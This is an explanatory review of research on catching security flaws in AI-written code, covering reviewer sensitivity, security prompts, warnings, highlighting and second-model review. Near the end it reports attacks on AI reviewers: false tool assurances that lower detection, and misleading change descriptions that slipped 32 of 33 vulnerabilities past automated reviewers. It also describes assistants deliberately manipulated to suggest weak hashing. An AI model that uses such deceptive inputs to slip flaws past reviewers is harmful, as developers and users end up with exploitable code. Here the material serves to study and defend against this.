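Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that it applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart. Applied to code review, the theory assumes that each piece of code gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that flawed code gives more on average. The reviewer objects when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. Reviewers can therefore differ in sensitivity, which is how well they tell flawed code from sound code, and in criterion, which is where they set the threshold.

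Let H be the share of flawed code that a reviewer flags, which is the catch rate, and F the share of sound code that the same reviewer flags, called the false-alarm rate. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of code, the formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

d′ is the sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.2) is −0.842. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

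Suppose Lena flags 60% of flawed code and 20% of sound code, while Paul flags 80% and 40%. Their sensitivities are

Lena: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095

Paul: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095.

Paul objects to code more readily, but he is no better at telling flawed code from sound code. This table shows what would happen if each reviewer checked 100 changes, ten of them flawed.

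| | Lena | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Sound changes flagged (of 90) | 18 | 36 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Criterion | 0.29 | −0.29 |

Paul catches two more flaws than Lena but raises 18 more needless objections. That is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more harm than nine needless objections, but Lena could get the same result by lowering her threshold. A more skilled reviewer might flag 80% of flawed code and only 20% of sound code, which gives a d′ of about 1.7.

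In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers judging AI-written assertions rejected 49% of the incorrect ones and 26% of the correct ones. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 0.6, meaning they were poor at telling the two apart, and a criterion of about 0.3, meaning they were also reluctant to reject assertions.

The same method can show what training changes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in recognising AI-generated images that showed analysts 50 such images and only seven real ones. d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved by only 0.12, which was not significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to have been skill rather than a greater tendency to answer "AI", which the imbalance in the images could have taught.

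Measuring one reviewer's skill takes many judgments. If Lena's figures came from 20 flawed and 20 sound changes, the 95% interval for her d′ would run from about 0.3 to 1.9. If a team ranks its reviewers on a few dozen changes, the ranking will mostly reflect chance.

### Years of experience

In a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 hired developers searched a small web application for security flaws. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, cites the experiment as evidence that such reviews find relatively few vulnerabilities. A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes what appears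 to be the same experiment. It adds that reviewers varied widely and that education did not predict their effectiveness either.

With only 30 people, the true correlation between experience and effectiveness would have to be about 0.5 for a standard test to detect it 80% of the time. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. If they had differed mainly in skill, the more skilled developers should have reported fewer false ones. Some may have been more willing to flag code, or may have searched for longer and reported more of everything. Nobody can calculate d′ from an open search like this, because there is no fixed number of secure places that a reviewer could have wrongly flagged.

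Jost and colleagues did find a benefit from experience in their larger Gemini trial, though they measured the security of participants' finished code, not how well participants reviewed code. They recruited 159 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, with an average of 6.5 years of programming experience. Each participant had two days to build part of a website in Python that lets users register, log in, and add or delete links, and all were asked to pay attention to security.

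Two researchers checked each of the 138 working solutions for five kinds of flaw and gave it a point for each kind it avoided. The table shows the percentage of solutions in each of the trial's three groups that had each flaw. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
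| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Unchecked input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The odds of passing a check were significantly higher with paid Gemini than without AI before correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 1.54, p = 0.025), but not after (p = 0.065). All three groups rated the security of their own code between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average, although they passed only about two of the five checks. People in the Java trial also thought well of insecure code, with or without an assistant.

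More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but the paper gives two sizes for the effect. In the text, an extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of passing a check by 1.43. The table of results gives 1.23, and both figures are statistically significant. The smaller figure is probably safer to use, because the same passage of the text also mentions a 23% rise in the odds, which matches the table. By that figure, five more years would add a quarter of a point for someone with an average score of about 2, compared with a little under half a point by the larger figure.

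Jost and colleagues estimated that paid Gemini raised the odds about as much as six to ten extra years of programming experience would. This hardly supports their conclusion that Gemini cannot fully substitute for experience. Both estimates are imprecise, but nothing in the results shows that experience matters more.

The trial also can't show that experienced developers are better at catching an assistant's mistakes. The analysis estimated one effect of experience across all three groups, including the people without AI, who had no suggestions to review. Experienced Gemini users might have rejected more bad suggestions, written better requests or done more of the work by hand. Eleven of them described checking Gemini's output against their own knowledge, but the researchers saw only what participants submitted.

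### Security training and security work

Among people with working solutions in the same trial, the 82 who reported some security experience scored 1.95 on average, compared with 2.20 for the 56 who reported none. The difference was not significant, but it was the opposite of what one would expect.

Among people who worked without AI, the two averages were almost identical (1.81 and 1.80). The gap came mostly from the paid Gemini group, where people with security experience averaged 2.00 and people without it averaged 2.68. Jost and colleagues suggest that security experience may make people overconfident and therefore less careful. Their data give this little support, because participants' ratings of their own security skills were not clearly related to their scores.

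People without security experience may have left more of the work to Gemini. One of them trusted its code, explaining, "I'm not knowledgeable enough about security implementations". Deferring to the assistant improves security when it writes safer code than the user would. But the gap in the paid group may also be due to chance, because it involves only 50 people and is one of several possible comparisons.

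The trial counted participants as having security experience if they had taken a security course, earned a certificate, done a spare-time project or held a job in the field. Of the 159 participants, 45 had taken a course and 42 had built security features, but only ten had worked for an IT security company and three had a degree in the subject. The result is therefore evidence about whether some exposure to security helps, but it provides very little evidence about specialists.

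Evidence on security specialists who use an assistant is scarce and mixed. In the experiment with poisoned tools, they did no better than other developers. In the Stanford experiment, people with security experience copied less of the assistant's code on only two of the five tasks.

### Knowing the particular weakness

For an experiment published in 2021, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program for managing employees' vacations. The researchers told participants that the study was about code review and did not mention security.

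For 80 people, the change contained an SQL query built by joining strings. For the other 66, it contained a function that, in outline, looked like this:

```java
double cost(int days, int level) {
    return days * priceMultiplier(level) * 10;
}
```

The program lets an employee buy −5 days, and then pays the employee instead of charging them. This flaw and the SQL injection flaw both arise because the program uses what a user enters without making sure it is safe, and neither takes deep expertise to fix. But textbooks describe the standard SQL injection attack, while a reviewer has to come up with the idea of entering a negative number.

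In the first review, 52 of the 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The share who found the SQL injection was about three times as high. Braz and colleagues write that people were seven times more likely to find it, but seven is the ratio of the odds.

Both versions also contained a planted ordinary bug. Of the reviewers given the unchecked number, 56% found it, compared with 49% of the SQL group, so they were not simply less able. Finding that bug did not clearly predict finding the vulnerability, so being good at spotting bugs does not necessarily mean being good at spotting security flaws.

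Most people who found the SQL injection said they did so because it was common or because they had seen it or learned about it before. Those who found the unchecked number mostly credited a habit of checking inputs, which suggests that such a habit can partly make up for not knowing a specific attack.

The comparison has a weakness as evidence that familiarity matters, because it compares two flaws rather than people who know a flaw with people who don't. Reviewers can see the joined-up query on the screen, but they have to notice that the check on the number is missing. This difference in visibility could explain part of the gap.

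Comparisons between individual reviewers give less clear results. In a regression, neither years of experience nor security courses significantly predicted who found the vulnerability. People who reviewed code more frequently were more likely to find it, as were people who said they thought about vulnerabilities while coding. One step up either scale multiplied the odds of finding it by 2.5 to 3. However, participants answered these questions after the review, when they knew the study was about security, and finding the vulnerability may have led some to rate their habits more highly.

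The regression is also a weak test of training and doesn't rule out a benefit from security courses. It includes 24 factors, and only 66 people found their vulnerability. The estimate for courses is compatible with anything from cutting the odds of finding the vulnerability by more than half to quadrupling them. In a simpler comparison within the SQL group, having taken a course was significantly related to finding the flaw (p = 0.03).

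The Gemini trial shows a similar link between knowledge and protection. Nineteen participants said they had taken measures against SQL injection, compared with four for cross-site request forgery and two for cross-site scripting. Across all groups, about 14% of the solutions were vulnerable to SQL injection, 95% to request forgery and 76% to cross-site scripting. Participants without AI had almost the same pattern, so Gemini's suggestions can't fully explain it.

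A reviewer who understands a weakness may still not know how a particular library handles it. One Gemini user, trying to prevent SQL injection, believed that the query's input placeholder should be `%s`. Gemini had correctly used a question mark. The user wrongly corrected it, then discovered that Gemini had been right. Database libraries use different placeholders, so a reviewer who knows only one library can raise a false alarm about code written for another.

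### Reviewers who are not looking for security

Reviewers can miss a weakness they know about when their attention is on something else. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told all the reviewers that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that.

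Most of the people who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Three said instead that they had noticed the query the first time but were not sure it was a problem. The warning made them more willing to object, and they did not need more skill to do so.

In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people different instructions for reviewing a 160-line code change. The code registered users for a web service and had two flaws. It protected passwords with the outdated hash function MD5, and if the database reported an error, it wrote the whole query, including the user's personal data, to a log file.

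| Instructions | People | Found the log leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last figure comes from the published counts, 28 of 41, although the paper gives 61%. Its headline claim that the instruction made detection eight times more likely is again an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled.

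The instruction made far more difference than anything in the reviewers' backgrounds. Years of professional experience had no measurable effect on whether reviewers found either flaw. Reviewers who habitually thought about vulnerabilities while coding were more likely to find the log leak, but not the use of MD5.

Reviewers' explanations again suggest that catching a flaw depends on specific knowledge. The only person who noticed the log leak without being asked to look for security problems worked at a bank, which sent its staff warnings about card numbers in log files. Most of those who were asked to look for security problems but still missed MD5 said they lacked knowledge or experience. A checklist didn't necessarily supply that knowledge, as one reviewer with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

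Before the experiment, two security engineers tried the task and each found both flaws. Fewer than half of the ordinary reviewers who were looking for security problems found even the log leak, so two of them chosen at random would both find the two flaws at most about one time in five. This is weak evidence that specialists do better, but it is one of the few direct observations of specialists reviewing code.

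Neither experiment shows whether instructions make reviewers better at telling vulnerable code from sound code, because every change contained a vulnerability and the researchers did not report false alarms. Reviewers had to name the actual flaw, so they could not succeed just by being suspicious of everything. But those looking for security flaws may also have raised more objections to sound code, which a team would have to spend time on.

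Experienced reviewers do not always consider security unprompted. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), 84% of respondents had at least three years of professional experience, and 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Only nine respondents mentioned security when the researchers asked what they focused on in code review, but 111 said they always considered it after the researchers brought it up.

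### Beginners reading AI-written code

General programming skill does matter among beginners, because nobody can review code that they can't read. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed a single programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Code Llama had written for the problem and predicted what it would actually return. Half of the functions were wrong, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

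One function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. In outline, a faulty version looked like this:

```python
def reverse_words(words):
    words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    words.sort()
    return [w[::-1] for w in words]
```

The expression `w[::-1]` reverses a word. Given "cat" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "tac", but its last line reverses each word a second time, so it returns "dog" and "cat".

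The students got all three answers right for the description in 59% of the tasks, but for the code in only 32.5%. Even when they understood the description, they got the code right only 42% of the time. Twenty-nine of the 32 students predicted at least once that faulty code would return the intended result.

Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. However, 18 of the students reported unfamiliar Python features, so some may instead have been unable to follow the code and guessed the intended result. The 32.5% may even overstate how well the students understood the code, because a student who gave the intended result would be right whenever the function was correct.

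The study tested correctness, not security, and included no professionals for comparison. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, advanced programmers repaired silent defects far more often than beginners did. So general skill seems to matter a good deal when comparing people who can barely read code with people who read it well. Most reviewers in the experiments by Edmundson and by Braz could already read code, which may be why more years of experience made so little difference.

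### Experts and AI-written code

Few experiments have studied how experts handle vulnerabilities in AI-written code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which tests how well developers fix vulnerabilities with AI help, notes that earlier experiments focused on writing code from scratch and that studies of repairs were not controlled. Among the 14 professionals whom Bappy and colleagues observed working with an agent, the one who noticed the missing login check had only about a year and a half of experience. The researchers attribute reviewers' success to specific security knowledge and checking habits. This explanation fits the experiments with human-written code, but it is based on only two successful reviewers.

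For now, teams have better reason to choose a reviewer who knows the kind of flaw a code suggestion might contain than one with more years of experience. The reviewer also needs to look for security problems, which even experts may not do.

Reviewers may need different knowledge as models improve. Current models already avoid SQL injection in most cases, so more of the flaws that reach a reviewer will resemble the vacation program's missing check. To catch those, a reviewer needs to know what the program should allow and routinely ask what happens when a user enters something absurd.

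An experiment could test this by measuring what each reviewer knows about particular weaknesses, then having everyone judge flawed and repaired versions of AI-written programs. To detect a difference in d′ between specialists and other developers as large as the one from the image training, it would need at least about 440 judgments of flawed code and as many of repaired code from each group. If each person judged 20 programs of each kind, each group would need a little over 20 people.

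## Warnings, prompts and second reviews that change what is accepted

Few suggestions reach a reviewer who knows the relevant weakness. A team can still affect which code it accepts by adding security requirements to the request, showing warnings beside the code, making developers think before they see the code, or having a second model review it. The evidence is strongest for adding requirements to the request. It is weaker for warnings that code may be insecure, and an automated review that finds nothing can make people less careful.

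### Security requirements in the request

In a 2026 experiment, Andročec measured the effect of including security requirements that developers usually leave out of their requests. He prepared 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user, and gave them to two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with the same paragraph of security requirements added. These requirements included SQL queries with placeholders, salted password hashing, and checks that users can reach only their own records. He then tested the 400 applications with scanners and automated attacks.

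One of the simplest specifications is for a page where visitors type their name and receive a greeting. It doesn't mention that a visitor could type a script instead. The added paragraph covers this case by requiring the application to neutralise input before displaying it.

The scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application (95% interval 29% to 40%) when the applications were built with the paragraph, and both agents improved about equally. High-severity problems in the applications' own code fell by nearly half. The paragraph did not seem to break anything either, since five applications built without it failed to start, compared with three built with it.

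With the paragraph, the median time to build an application rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex, a small increase compared with the time a human review takes. The applications also declared about twice as many external libraries, all of which somebody has to keep up to date. Requirements for secure sessions and password hashing led the agents to add login features even to some applications that had no users. The applications built with the paragraph had more high-severity warnings about outdated or vulnerable libraries, although the number of such warnings per library did not rise.

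These are counts of scanner reports, and Andročec did not confirm that any of the problems were exploitable. Some of the improvement may come from requirements such as security headers, whose absence is easy for a scanner to detect but less serious than a missing access check.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. When Blain and Noiseux told models to follow security best practices, the share of vulnerable programs fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large (six of 50 programs) but rose by two for Llama 3.3 (one of 50). Andročec also cites work by Kharma and colleagues in which prompting changed the types of weakness in the code without significantly reducing their number.

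More specific instructions seem to work better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites another prompt by Kharma and colleagues, which combined general rules with advice on the particular CWE and cut vulnerabilities by 94.5%. Ordinary developers are unlikely to match that figure, because the prompt addressed the weakness that each task was designed to test, and developers usually don't know in advance which flaw the assistant will introduce.

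A team can put its requirements in an agent's file of standing instructions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, recommends this and advises teams to keep the instructions concise, specific and actionable. OpenSSF (2025) lists the files that common assistants use. In the simple model of acceptance, such instructions lower f, the share of flawed suggestions, so they help even when the developer accepts every suggestion without reading it.

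### Warnings about an insecure suggestion

A warning is meant to change what the developer does with a suggestion while leaving the suggestion as it is. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*. They recruited 76 freelance developers for a password-storage task in an online laboratory and divided them among four conditions. In three, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, a fast, outdated hash function.

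The researchers prompted developers to consider security, warned them about insecure AI suggestions, and gave them password storage guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, and NIST, the US standards agency. All three remedies made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those told that the assistant's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They believed it was secure, and many were confident about it.

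The 32% figure is imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 19 people, and 32% would be six of them, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 13% to 57%.

How much the warning helped depends on how many developers would have accepted MD5 without it. In the poisoned-tool experiment by Oh and colleagues, developers received no warning, and eight of the ten who used a request tool submitted the weak encryption mode it suggested. If a similar share would have accepted MD5, the warning prevented more than half of the acceptances, which would be a large effect. But this is only a guess, because the two experiments had different tasks and participants.

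Some developers accepted MD5 despite a warning. A warning alone cannot fix this, because someone who believes MD5 is adequate can reasonably take the warning for a false alarm. A more useful warning would explain that attackers can test billions of password guesses a second against MD5 and that bcrypt is a common replacement.

Real warnings would also often be wrong, whereas the planted advice in the MD5 experiment really was bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions are flawed, and a tool flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It will issue 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so a developer who investigates them all will find that about 70% are false. According to Andročec, false alarms are the main reason developers do not adopt security scanners.

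Assistants already give some security warnings without being asked. Among the 69 logged ChatGPT conversations in which the model raised security first, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* counted 49 with broad remarks, such as reminders to consider privacy and security, and 24 with details that applied to the user's own code. Users went on to ask more about security in only 14 of the 69. In one of these, ChatGPT recommended a safe form of SQL query and the user asked it to rewrite the code that way. Some of the other users may have acted on the advice without replying, but a remark at the end of a working answer is evidently easy to overlook.

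### Highlighting uncertain code

A tool could draw attention to particular parts of a suggestion instead of warning about all of it. Language models produce code in small pieces called tokens, each a word, a symbol or part of one. At each step, the model calculates

P(next token | request and code so far)

for every possible token, and the tool could shade the tokens that had a low probability, much as a spell checker underlines doubtful words.

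Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this idea with 30 employees of a large US technology company. Each repaired three short, faulty Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex. One program had no highlights. In another, the tool shaded every token with a probability below 0.694. In the third, it shaded the tokens programmers were most likely to change. To find those, the researchers had nine other people repair the programs beforehand, six per program, and marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. Each method shaded about 200 characters across the three programs.

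| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Shaded tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Shading low-probability tokens did not help on any measure. Shading the tokens that others had edited made people significantly faster than shading low-probability ones. The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), although the sample was small and many people reached the time limit.

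One program was supposed to write a number in base 7 but added an extra 0 to every result. Low-probability shading marked correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the other method marked only the extra 0.

Token probability is a poor guide to whether code is correct because it measures how many plausible ways there were to continue. A variable might be called `total`, `result` or `answer`, so each name has a low probability even though all three would work. A mistake can have a high probability if it is common in the code that the model learned from. Blain and Noiseux set their models to pick the most probable token at every step, and all seven produced C code that reserved memory without checking for overflow.

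Vulnerabilities caused by a missing check are even harder to highlight, because there is no token to shade. The function that let strangers edit each other's profiles lacked such a check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version could learn from logs of how programmers change suggested code. This would avoid the first problem but not the second, because programmers rarely change a silent flaw, so the tool would learn to leave it unshaded. The base-7 program is a small example. Deleting the 0 makes it pass every test, but it still fails in one case that the tests do not cover, and the shading did not point to that case.

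People also changed unshaded code less often when the edit-based highlights were present than when there were none. This saved effort in the experiment because the important errors were shaded. But if a security flaw caused no visible error and was left unshaded, the same habit would make the developer less likely to fix it.

### Thinking before the suggestion appears

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can rely on an aid, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions. The technique is best known from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

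Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not transfer directly to code, because a developer who asks for a function usually has not written a version of their own. They could commit to requirements instead. Before seeing the path check from the Stanford experiment, for instance, a developer might have to list the ways someone could escape from the directory, and then compare the suggestion with the list. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a silent defect had never examined the relevant risk, and a list made in advance might have pointed them to it. However, a developer who had never heard of symbolic links would not know to list them.

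Using this for every suggestion would take too long. At two minutes of thought each, 60 suggestions would take up two hours of a working day. A tool could ask for the list only when a change touches logins, payments or file access, or once at the start of an agent's task.

Another approach is to show several versions of the same code, so that differences between them reveal a choice the developer had not noticed. Suppose a model joins strings in 40% of its answers to a request for a database query and uses a placeholder in the rest. If the answers are independent, two of them will differ with probability

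2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Showing a developer several AI-generated versions of the same code works best on flaws that the model makes only sometimes. Two versions of a query then have a good chance of differing, which shows the developer that there are two ways to write it, though not which is safe. If the model gets a task wrong 95% of the time, two answers will differ in less than 10% of cases and share the flaw in about 90%, and their agreement could falsely reassure the developer.

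Liu and Gao tested a form of cognitive forcing on code security, but their reviewers were AI models. The models had to commit to a verdict before seeing another tool's evidence, and such instructions did not reliably make them more critical. Buçinca's findings about people come from other kinds of decisions, so they cannot show how many vulnerabilities a developer would catch. There is even less evidence for showing developers several versions of the code. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite interviews by Sun and colleagues in which programmers asked for alternatives to uncertain code, but these requests don't show whether alternatives would have helped them notice problems.

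### Review by a second model

Models often identify their own code as vulnerable when asked to review it. Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs in which their solver had proved a vulnerability and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o identified 12 of 18.

This seems to strongly support a separate review, since telling the same models to write secure code had only a small effect. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models know about these flaws but fail to apply that knowledge when they write code. However, the test included only vulnerable programs, so a model that flags 79% of all code, secure or not, would have scored just as well.

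Tests that include repaired code are less encouraging. Liu and Gao paired vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects with their patched versions. In a preliminary test, the model deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in only ten of 30 pairs, when random guessing would get seven or eight. They also found that some models flagged nearly every function. The functions came without the surrounding program, which makes the task harder, and a stronger model with access to the whole project might do much better.

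A review can still make code safer if the model fixes the problems found. Surikov had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-sensitive tasks. A second model reviewed each program, and the first model then revised it using the review and information about known attacks and safe practice. In another version, the first model also received reports from two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit. The table gives the average number of scanner findings per program.

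| Model | First draft | After review | After review with scanner reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

On average, findings fell by 42% after the review and by 57% when the model also had the scanner reports. The second figure overstates the improvement because the same scanners supplied the reports and measured the result. A model could clear their findings without removing flaws they don't detect.

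Surikov attributes the small improvement for Opus 4.8 to its cleaner first drafts. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 4.6 started with more findings than Opus and ended with fewer. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions, depending on the model and the process, introduced a new type of finding. The revised code therefore needs another scan, and a developer who read the first draft has to read the revision too.

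### Reassuring reports

A model that reviews code often receives the output of other tools, and in their main experiment Liu and Gao tested what happens when that output is wrong. They gave eleven configurations of AI models notes from an analysis tool about each function. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a safety check was present or false warnings that one was missing.

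False assurances did much more damage than false alarms, which never significantly reduced accuracy. The assurances lowered the share of real vulnerabilities detected by 11 percentage points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. A model given a false alarm usually searched for the supposedly missing check, found it and disputed the alarm, but an assurance gave it no such reason to search. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

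Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify looked promising at first but failed on new data. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the reviewing model which notes were false. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model (p = 0.002) and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant. The method requires at least one extra request per review.

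Liu and Gao also describe an attack on this kind of trust. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions of proposed code changes and, after refining them, got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated reviewers used in production.

People can make the same mistake when an automated review finds nothing. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one. A developer who sees a clean report may likewise read the change more quickly, or not at all.

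Let r be the share of flaws that the automated review catches, c₀ the share that a developer catches without a report, and c₁ the share that the developer catches after a clean one. If somebody repairs every flaw that the automated review finds, the total catch rate with the review is

r + (1 − r) × c₁.

An automated review lowers the total share of flaws caught when the share it catches, r, is below (c₀ − c₁)/(1 − c₁). Suppose developers normally catch 40% of flaws (c₀) but only 10% after a clean report (c₁). The review must then catch at least a third of the flaws to keep the total at 40%. A review that catches 70% raises the total to 73%. The scanners Semgrep and Bandit caught only two of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had proved. A review with that catch rate would lower the total to 12%.

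It is partly reasonable for developers to read a change less closely after a clean report. If half of all changes to login code are flawed, and a reviewing model flags 70% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, a change that passes has a 27% chance of being flawed, down from 50%. That risk is still high enough to justify a careful read. The remaining flaws are the ones the model missed, so they may also be harder for a person to find.

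A tool's report would be less misleading if it listed what the tool had checked. Developers are likely to trust "No problems found" more than a note that the tool checked three database queries but did not check who may edit which profile.

### Correcting finished code

A correct objection raised after code is written can be as effective as an instruction given beforehand. In the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues, 41 of the 80 freelancers first stored passwords as plain text or in a form that anyone could reverse. The researchers asked those 41 to revise their code and store the passwords securely, and 35 sent a new version. The other six did not change their code, most of them because they believed the passwords were already encrypted or otherwise safe.

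Half of the 80 freelancers received a security instruction before they started. The published individual scores show how many in each half reached good industry practice, which meant six points out of seven.

| Instruction to store passwords securely | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting (40 people) | 19 | 22 |
| Only after an insecure first version (40 people) | 4 | 20 |

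The people who heard about security only at the end did about as well as those who heard at the start, but they had to do a second round of work. About half of each group still stored passwords inadequately, often because they used a fast hash function or no salt. A correction that named bcrypt might have helped them more.

This result depends on somebody noticing the plain text. The researchers could see it by looking at the database, and their objections were always right. A reviewer searching for less obvious flaws would miss some and flag some secure code as flawed.

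### Better detection or more wariness

Some interventions help developers tell flawed code from sound code, while others only make them warier. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Encouraging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, perhaps because they also rejected good advice.

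| Intervention | Does it improve detection? |
|---|---|
| Security requirements in the request | not its purpose; fewer flaws reach the developer |
| Warning about an insecure suggestion | unclear, since the planted advice was always bad |
| General call for scepticism | no |
| Shading of low-probability tokens | no sign of it |
| Shading of tokens that others edited | possibly, for errors that others had noticed |
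| Security review by a model | uncertain, and weak in a small test that included repaired code |
| Separate check of each tool's claims | yes for one AI reviewer, unclear for another |
| Correction of a known flaw | no; someone else has already detected it |

Instructions to human reviewers are among the uncertain cases, because Braz and colleagues found large gains in their experiments but did not report false alarms.

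Most of this research also fails to measure how often warnings lead developers to reject sound code. A team that wants to try a warning can measure this with little extra work by showing it on some suggestions that a specialist has already found to be sound and counting how often developers reject them. If developers reject sound and flawed code equally often, the warning has only made them accept less.
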